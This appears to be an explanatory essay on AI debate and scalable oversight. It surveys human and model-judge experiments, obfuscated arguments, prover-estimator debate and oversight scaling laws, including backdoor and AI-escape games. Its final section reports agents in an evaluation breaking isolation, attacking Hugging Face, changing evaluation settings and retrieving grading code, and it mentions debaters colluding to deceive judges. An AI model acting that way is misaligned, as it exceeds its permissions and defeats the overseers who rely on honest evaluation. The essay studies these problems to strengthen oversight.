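The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that they expected most people to know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, lab-grown embryo models and supersonic aircraft. They divided each topic into ten subtopics and wrote one true and one false statement about each. Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in three speeches of up to 100 words, either against another copy of itself or as a consultant. It had no document to quote from, and no software checked its claims.

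One subtopic was US policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then decided the idea was not viable. In the debate, one side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and that the ban kept it off profitable American routes. The other side replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge can reject that reply at once if they have heard of Concorde, but otherwise must choose between two confident accounts.

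For that judge, the existence of Concorde is missing information, like a passage in a hidden story, except that the debater knows it only from memory and has no verified quote to prove it. The judge has to rely on how detailed and consistent each account is, and on anything else it knows. This is not a capability gap either, because understanding that an airliner existed takes no special skill.

The gap depended on a rule barring participants from consulting the internet, chatbots or books. Without it, anyone could have looked up Concorde in seconds.

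Each debater also had to argue from a general belief about the topic. The side with the false statement had to argue that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues added this requirement because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have said the same thing in different words. The requirement also committed the dishonest debater to a large falsehood, which is probably easier to catch than a small one.

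### How much people learned

Participants chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who had a consultant, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

The final accuracy of 57.6% is low, and with 92 people it is not reliably better than guessing. Because no text was hidden, there is no full-access baseline, but if a perfect score is used instead, debate closed 28% of the gap.

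The two groups also started ten points apart, which makes them harder to compare. Their final accuracies differ by 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 7.6. Their improvements differ by 18.8 points, a little over twice the standard error. Debate judges also had up to 600 words of argument to read, compared with at most 300 from the consultant.

Two other groups read debates and answered alone before discussing them with other judges. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, so the main group's 16.3-point gain was the largest of the three. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10.1-point gain is smaller than the main group's, but with 324 people it is unlikely to be due to chance.

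| | Right at first, then switched | Wrong at first, then switched |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Debate, main group | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Debate, all three groups | 25 of 157 (16%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |

These counts, calculated from the published percentages, show that debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did. Its advantage was that people rarely gave up right answers. Only the judge can challenge a lone consultant who defends a falsehood, while in a debate someone always defends the answer the judge already holds. People who ignored the debates would have kept all their answers, right or wrong, but a third of those who started with a wrong answer changed it.

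Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, compared with a rise from 58% to 68% in the main debate group.

Another 89 people read a debate about one subtopic and then answered a question about a different subtopic of the same topic. For example, someone who learns that supersonic airliners existed could use that fact to answer a question about an accident involving one in 2000. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carried over. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the participants may have done no better than guessing.

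### Model judges who already knew the answers

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

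Even the smallest models started well ahead of the people. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the facts were probably in the models' training data, which left little room for improvement. The five larger models had closed most of the knowledge gap before the debate began, which put them in much the same position as a judge who can solve a word problem alone.

The results do not show that people judge debates better than AI models do, although the paper's title contrasts people with weaker models. All five larger models were more accurate after the debates than the people were. GPT-5.2 closed 0.37 of its gap to a perfect score, while people closed 0.28 of theirs. Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy after the debates, but the loss was not statistically significant. It lost slightly more with a consultant, falling from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041).

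The small models did badly because they tended to choose whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Their accuracy therefore reveals little about whether the arguments were informative.

A fairer comparison would use facts that the judging models could not have learned, such as discoveries made after their training ended. The debaters would then need another way to learn those facts.

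### Measuring the gap with general benchmarks

Carro and colleagues chose the model judges by their scores on general benchmarks, which were lower than Opus 4.5's. They defend this choice in an appendix. Like Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, they expect superhuman systems to surpass people in many abilities at once, so an experiment that varies only what the judge can read leaves out most of the difference between them. A general score covers more of that difference, including persuasiveness, which earlier research found to grow with capability among Claude models. The researchers also asked every judge for an answer before the debate, to check directly whether it already knew the correct one.

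In this experiment, however, that check is evidence against relying on the benchmarks, because a model can rank lower overall and still answer these particular questions correctly, as the larger judges mostly could. The researchers did not report how many questions Opus 4.5 could answer, arguing that knowledge is only part of a debater's skill because a debater must also argue against answers it would otherwise give. That is reasonable, but without the figure it is hard to tell how much the debater could teach the judge.

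Even the models' general ranking is uncertain. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.2 scored 50 on one broad index at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49. Carro and colleagues do not report which reasoning setting they used, so their GPT-5.2 judge may have been weaker than the version that scored 50. Still, the only model judge with a significant gain may have been about as capable as the debaters.

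This complicates their suggestion that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. They suggest that Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters and the small models too weak to assess the arguments, though they call this interpretation tentative. But GPT-5.2 was probably closer to Opus 4.5 than the older Sonnet 4 was, and it still gained from debate.

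In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues also measured the gap on a single scale, Elo ratings. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of the methods tested at a given gap, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger. Researchers can use such ratings to study how oversight changes with the size of the gap, but not to identify what the judge lacks.

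### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), combines a knowledge gap with an information gap. GPT-4o debated 121 claims about COVID-19, including one that talking can leave droplets in the air for 8 to 14 minutes. For each claim, the researchers collected the top 15 web search results and had GPT-4o expand their short extracts. They included misinformation as well as reliable sources so that both sides had sources to cite.

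The debaters and consultants could read this material but the judges could not, as in a debate about a hidden story. Unlike in those debates, no software compared the citations with the sources. Instructions for some of the model judges called evidence "verified" if it merely came with a web address, so a judge who trusted that label would have been relying on the debater's word.

Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The study also covered climate claims, but only model judges assessed those. The researchers chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 people who had already judged consultancies, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's ten-point lead may therefore come from better and more practised judges.

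One consultancy shows that a citation can do little to help a judge find the truth. The judge was 75% confident in the true claim that air conditioning systems can carry droplets containing the coronavirus. The consultant, assigned to deny it, cited a study of an outbreak in a restaurant, where air conditioning may have helped spread the virus, but blamed the direction of the airflow instead. The judge asked good questions about why an infected person's air conditioner would not contain droplets and, later, whether air conditioners recirculate air, but the consultant kept returning to poor ventilation. The judge ended up 100% confident that the claim was false.

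### Judges who start out wrong

A judge who has not read a story usually starts near even odds. Some people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues started much lower. The 45 in the main debate group who held a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft did not exist, were right about the specific statements only 20% of the time, though they may have reasoned well from that belief.

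A calculation shows why this is a separate kind of weakness. Suppose the arguments in a debate would move an undecided judge from 50% to 76% confidence in the truth. They have multiplied the odds by 0.76 ÷ 0.24, or about 3.2. Now suppose another judge hears the same arguments and gives them the same weight, but starts with only 10% confidence in the truth:

odds after the debate = (0.10 ÷ 0.90) × 3.17 ≈ 0.35

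That is a probability of about 26%, so the second judge still chooses the wrong answer. This judge has the same evidence and the same skill as the first, and weighs the arguments correctly. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, would make the problem worse.

The results are consistent with this. Debate raised the accuracy of people with a false general belief from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among those with a true general belief. Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

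Rahman and colleagues found that confident errors were harder to correct. After a debate, judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one 62% of the time if their initial confidence was below 40%, but only 33% of the time if it was above 70%. After a consultancy, judges corrected 42% of their confident errors, which is not significantly different from the 33% after a debate. As with the unfamiliar topics, debate mainly protected correct beliefs. Among judges who were confident and right, 13% abandoned their answer after a debate, compared with 27% after a consultancy.

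A judge's general outlook poorly predicted these errors. Half of the judges held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half believed that it was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. In the debate sessions, the two groups started with almost the same accuracy on the specific claims, at 64.2% and 62.0%. They differed more when a consultant wrongly contradicted a judge who was right. Mainstream judges then kept their answer 39.5% of the time and sceptical judges 60.9%, possibly because the sceptics were also more sceptical of the consultant.

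A judge's beliefs about the adviser can matter as much as their beliefs about the subject. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an AI model was usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 people questioned a model about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions, and the people were right on 71% after talking to it. Showing them arguments for both answers did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but it did help when the model was wrong.

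In the second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They scored 73% to 74%, while the AI answers they were checking scored 75%. Research made them more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong. Carro and colleagues had forbidden internet access, but allowing it here did not by itself make people more accurate than if they had simply trusted the AI.

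Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the chats from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. On the exam questions, people who had longer conversations with the assistant were less likely to be right. This suggests that some of the original gain came from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the assistant's answers on the rest.

Researchers have also tried to give model judges false beliefs, but the results are hard to interpret. Carro and colleagues told models to judge from a mistaken general belief, stay in character, ignore their general knowledge and change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. GPT-5.2 answered 85% of the questions correctly when it had no role to play, so its low score may reflect how well it played the role rather than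 how a mistaken judge would respond.

Debaters have starting beliefs as well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. This gives the truth an advantage when the debaters know it, but would favour a falsehood if both debaters believed it.

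## Which gap the overseers of superhuman systems would face

Experimenters can choose how to make a judge weak, but the people who oversee superhuman systems won't have that choice. The experiments with hidden stories are the better guide if overseers' main problem is that the systems draw on material they haven't seen, and the experiments on logic puzzles, code and mathematics are better if overseers can see everything but can't reason about it well enough. There are good arguments for both possibilities, and one kind of gap can turn into the other.

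### The case for an information gap

An AI system can take in far more material than its overseer can read. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) expected that some questions would be too large to show a person, such as one about a ten-billion-pixel picture of the sky or a request for the best article about cats on the internet. They proposed letting the debaters reveal small parts of the material, such as a section of a web page. They warned that, as with quoting from a hidden story, this works only if the debaters can't fake what they reveal.

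A system's internal workings also contain information about how it produced its output, and even an overseer smarter than the system may lack that information. Paul Christiano called this difficulty the *informed oversight problem*. Suppose a developer wants a model to write original stories, and the model copies a passage from an obscure novel. The overseer can read the whole story but would have to know the novel to notice the copying.

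An overseer who refused to approve anything whose origin or purpose is unclear would lose much of the benefit of a more capable system. Training on a huge number of examples can teach a system to do things that work for reasons nobody can easily state, and the overseer would have to forbid them all.

Asking the system to explain itself doesn't solve the problem either. According to research reviewed in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a model's account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the answer, and may omit things that biased it. The paper therefore recommends checking the claim or the argument for it, whatever process produced them. That is enough for a mathematical proof, which is right or wrong no matter where it came from, but not when the overseer needs to know whether a model put a fault into a program by accident or on purpose.

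### The case for a capability gap

Developers can often give overseers access to documents, code and logs, but not the ability to understand everything in them. In the board game Go, for example, everyone can see the whole board, but Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can judge a move by the Go program AlphaZero without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero.

Overseers can't be given superhuman reasoning or creativity either, which is why Kenton and colleagues wanted experiments to go beyond hidden texts. They also doubted that real overseers would have a perfect quote checker. Software can confirm that a sentence appears in a story, but it has no text to check against when a system predicts that a line of research will succeed.

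The capability gap may be modest at any one time. Kenton and colleagues used a smaller model as judge in their 2026 training experiment because they expect developers to use each generation of models to supervise the next. They see a similar threat from "slightly-superhuman AI", whose mistakes a person could no longer reliably catch. If each generation supervises the next, no judge has to supervise a system vastly more capable than itself.

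But an overseer who is only slightly less skilled than the system can still have a great deal to read. Kenton and colleagues list kinds of work for which developers have no answer key and would need this sort of oversight. The list includes summaries of long documents and the records of coding agents, and much of the difficulty for a human overseer of either would be the amount of reading.

### How time turns one gap into the other

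The distinction between the two gaps doesn't account for how much time the judge has. A reviewer who reads 50 lines of code a minute would need 333 hours to read the million-line program. In one hour, the reviewer could read 3,000 lines, or 0.3% of the program, and the rest would in effect be hidden. A reviewer who understood the code and had unlimited time would face neither gap.

Debaters can also turn superior reasoning into information. A skilled programmer may need a week to discover that a program fails when a list is empty. The programmer then knows a fact that the judge doesn't, and the judge may be able to confirm it in a minute, with much less skill than it took to find.

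*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large code change might go. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value. The code's author traces the function and cites the documentation of a library it uses. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

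Converting an information gap into a capability gap is less helpful than the reverse. An overseer with access to every bit that a security system sends over a network has no information gap, but might still lack the skill to tell whether the traffic is harmless.

Irving and colleagues used both kinds of gap in the paper that introduced debate. In their proofs, the judge can do only a limited amount of computation. One example is counting the primes below a very large limit. Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, so Bob points to a half with a wrong count and Alice divides it again. For a limit of one billion, about 30 halvings leave a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

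Their experiment instead limited what the judge could see. Most AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people, so the researchers couldn't easily set up a debate between systems that reasoned better than the judge. They wrote that they would replace "thinks better" with "knows more". The judge was an image classifier they had trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. Each named a digit, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time.

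The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel and stick to it. When the liar could change the claim during the game, the honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

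The debaters in this experiment helped the judge by choosing informative evidence. They never had to break a long computation into steps the judge could check, which is the task the proofs address. The later experiments with hidden stories differ from those on mathematics and code in the same way.

### How little a judge has to read

In a later theory paper, *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's work more directly by counting how many bits of a debate and of the original problem a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. They call the smallest possible number the *debate query complexity*.

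Suppose a computation consists of a million simple logical operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob either accepts them all or points to one result that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs. The number of bits the judge must inspect is at most:

log₂(number of operations) + 3

For a million operations that is about 23 bits, and for a billion it is about 33. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. So in theory, a judge with almost no time to read can do as well as one who reads everything.

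The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the wrong operation if there is one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already relaxed this assumption. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing power, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation under debate is.

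They illustrate this with a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so every passage has to be right, but experts can't read an entire contract each time the model needs feedback. With this kind of debate, a person would read a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract.

In return, the debaters have to write out their complete reasoning in a form that people could check if they had enough time. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible because the version people could check can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when a version another AI could check is short.

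*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends these guarantees from two debaters to protocols in which one system has to convince the judge. In both cases, the theory still treats human judgment as the standard of what is correct. It allows for a judge who has no time to read the whole argument, but not for one who reads a single step and gets it wrong, as the judge in DeepMind's logic puzzles did.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* examines what happens when people make mistakes while checking claims. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but each one also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and one failure is enough to reject the claim, a true claim passes 20 checks only about 67% of the time. Smaller checks therefore have to be much easier as well as shorter. In the paper's example, five random tests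 of a matrix multiplication are reliable enough, but repeating the whole multiplication with the same effort is not. This result depends on assumptions about how hard people find each task.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A short debate about a long argument works only if somebody can point to the wrong step. In the physics debates of 2020, the dishonest debater could prevent this by making an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument* in *Debate update*.

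A debater can build such an argument without knowing where it goes wrong. The debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim with another chosen the same way. After many repetitions, the argument is likely to contain several false claims that sound reasonable.

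Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is the product of smaller numbers without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no such factors and split the claim in two, saying that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one half is false but can't tell which. A debater who could always tell could find the factors by repeating the process, and factoring numbers of this size is extremely hard. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different. In their physics debates, they found no such way to tell honest and dishonest arguments apart.

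Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. The judge can see and understand every step but has time to check only 20. If neither debater knows which step is wrong, the judge has a 2% chance of finding the error. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument of the same length.

In this problem, the judge can see the whole argument and follow each step. The debaters know more than the judge about whether the conclusion is true, but they can't convey that knowledge by quoting a passage or giving the judge a step to check. The problem is therefore not quite an information gap or a capability gap.

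Barnes and Christiano think this could be common. Long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% sure of something, but the expert may not be able to write an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson. The expert uses concepts that make the reasoning short. Without them, the layperson needs a much longer version, in which the expert might not be able to find a mistake. An AI system that has learned from more examples than anyone could read may be in the same position.

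They conclude that in such cases a judge can trust an argument that is short enough for random checking to find a flaw, or one that is robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

In response to this problem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

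In the RSA-2048 example, Bob can give each half an even chance of being true. Alice can win only by picking an estimate that she can tell is too high or too low. If she doesn't know where the factors are either, she can't do this reliably, so Bob wins, whereas before, her ignorance protected her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can produce good enough estimates with not much more computation than Alice uses.

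But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their smaller claims. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

Suppose a conclusion is true only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each claim has a 99.9% probability, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%, but if each has a 99% probability, that falls to about 37%. An honest prover who relied on this argument could lose because of tiny differences between estimates of each claim's probability. The prover would need a different argument for the same conclusion, such as a large set of software tests that together make it likely that a program is correct, even if some of the tests are weak evidence.

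The method needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Without stability, an honest estimator can still win on average against a prover defending a false claim, but the judge may reject true claims for which nobody can find a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of arguments that depend on precise values for vague judgments. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier, incorrect definition of stability and the error it led to in the main theorem.

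The theorem doesn't show how often real problems have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs are a hard case because one false step can invalidate them, and so are software bugs that appear only under rare conditions that ordinary tests miss.

### What happens as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system becomes more capable. They measured general ability by models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. They had models play four games in which a weaker overseer tries to catch or correctly judge a stronger opponent.

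| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A gap of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The success rates come from lines fitted to the results, and Engels and colleagues expect the rates to fall further for larger gaps.

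The estimated success rate of 51.7% in Debate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. It is much higher than the rates in the other games, but in those games an overseer acting at random would almost never win.

The estimates also don't separate the effect of hidden information from that of lesser skill. Engels and colleagues found that more capable judges did better on QuALITY, where the judge couldn't see the story, and on TruthfulQA, where there was no text to hide. On BoolQ, where the articles were hidden, the judge's ability made little difference. In Backdoor Code, the overseer could read the whole program except for its comments. More capable attackers won more often because they more often produced a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than weaker attackers' were.

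The success rates allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. This resembles the plan of using each generation of models to judge the next. Every step has to succeed, so dividing a large gap into smaller ones doesn't always help.

Under the Elo formula, whether it helps to split a gap in ability into smaller steps depends on how much the game favours the overseer. Suppose overseers and opponents of equal general ability are evenly matched, and both improve at the same rate. An overseer 400 points behind then has a 9% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, the chance is 24% at each step and 6% for both. Now suppose the game favours the overseer by 600 points when both have the same general ability. A single step of 400 points then has a 76% chance of success, and two steps of 200 points have an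 83% chance of both succeeding.

A modest gap between generations is therefore most reassuring if catching a mistake or a deception is much easier than producing one, which is not true of the obfuscated arguments. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues warn that real errors could compound from one step to the next.

### Reviewing 722 mathematics manuscripts

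On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

Reviewers didn't need to see how the model had found its proofs, because a proof has to contain everything needed to check it. The model had about 4,000 problems to work on, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The manuscripts couldn't show reviewers how often it failed, which matters for deciding how far to trust its next proof but not for deciding whether a given proof is correct.

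The larger problem was the amount of reading. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. One mathematician reviewing a manuscript a week would need about eight years to get through the remaining 400 or so. Producing proofs can be very cheap by comparison. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reported that OpenAI spent about $2,000 on computing for ten earlier results.

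The sign error is mostly an example of this problem of time. Nothing about it was hidden, and a mathematician could recognise it without superhuman ability once somebody pointed to the line. A critic that had read everything could help a great deal with such errors, as it could help a hurried reviewer of a million lines of code.

Reviewers also faced a capability gap, since few mathematicians could follow work on so many different problems. In 2018, Irving and colleagues discussed a similar case, in which the proof is thousands of pages long and in a field the judge has never studied. Two debaters could narrow their dispute to one small inference. For example, if both accept that an object has some property, and that only one object can have it, a judge can conclude that the object is unique without understanding the property. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether people could do this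 reliably, or whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looked logical.

Computer checking removes much of this difficulty. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result. When the proof-checking language Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to follow each step to know that the formal theorem is true. A reviewer still has to confirm that the formal theorem means the same as the claim in the manuscript, but this usually requires much less reading than the proof would.

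Lean therefore checks reasoning much as quote-checking software checks quotations from a hidden story, but more completely, because it checks the whole proof while the quote checker can't tell whether a passage is misleading in context. Kenton and colleagues' doubt about a perfect checker applies less to mathematics than to work that nobody can state formally. Reviewers still had to check the manuscripts without code by reading them, and an error that neither the model nor a critic could find might remain in a long proof for years.

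### Reviewing the records of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

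The amount of reading was a problem here too, since an investigator who spent just ten minutes on each of the 1,200 agents would need 200 hours. Sampling can save most of that time when a behaviour is common. If 700 of the agents took part, a random sample of ten records would almost certainly include at least one of them. But if only five agents did something important, a sample of 100 records would have about a 35% chance of including at least one of them. Similarly, random checks will expose an argument with many flaws but can easily miss a single flaw.

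Some of the agents' conduct would also have been hard to follow from individual records. On 19 July, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). In such cases, a command may look harmless until the reader knows what another agent did earlier. The reader has to find the related records and understand how they fit together, so lack of time and lack of skill make each other worse.

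The agents' motives were hardest to see. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal answer keys. An investigator can confirm from the logs that an agent sent a message or ran a command, but the logs may not show why. Even if the agent wrote down its reasoning, it may have left out something that influenced its decision. More time and greater intelligence would help an investigator understand the records, but might not reveal a motive that is missing from them, which is the informed oversight problem.

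Debate could help with the part of the task that most resembles a hidden story. Two AI systems could search all the records, one arguing that an agent had taken part in the attack and the other that it hadn't. Software could check their quotations against the logs, which would provide a counterpart to verified quotes as long as the logs were complete and unaltered. Debate would also give the investigator some protection against the risk that a single adviser would leave out an incriminating message.

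That protection works only if the two systems remain opponents. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. The agents in this case had already found a way to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated, so an investigator would have good reason to choose debaters from a different developer and keep them apart.
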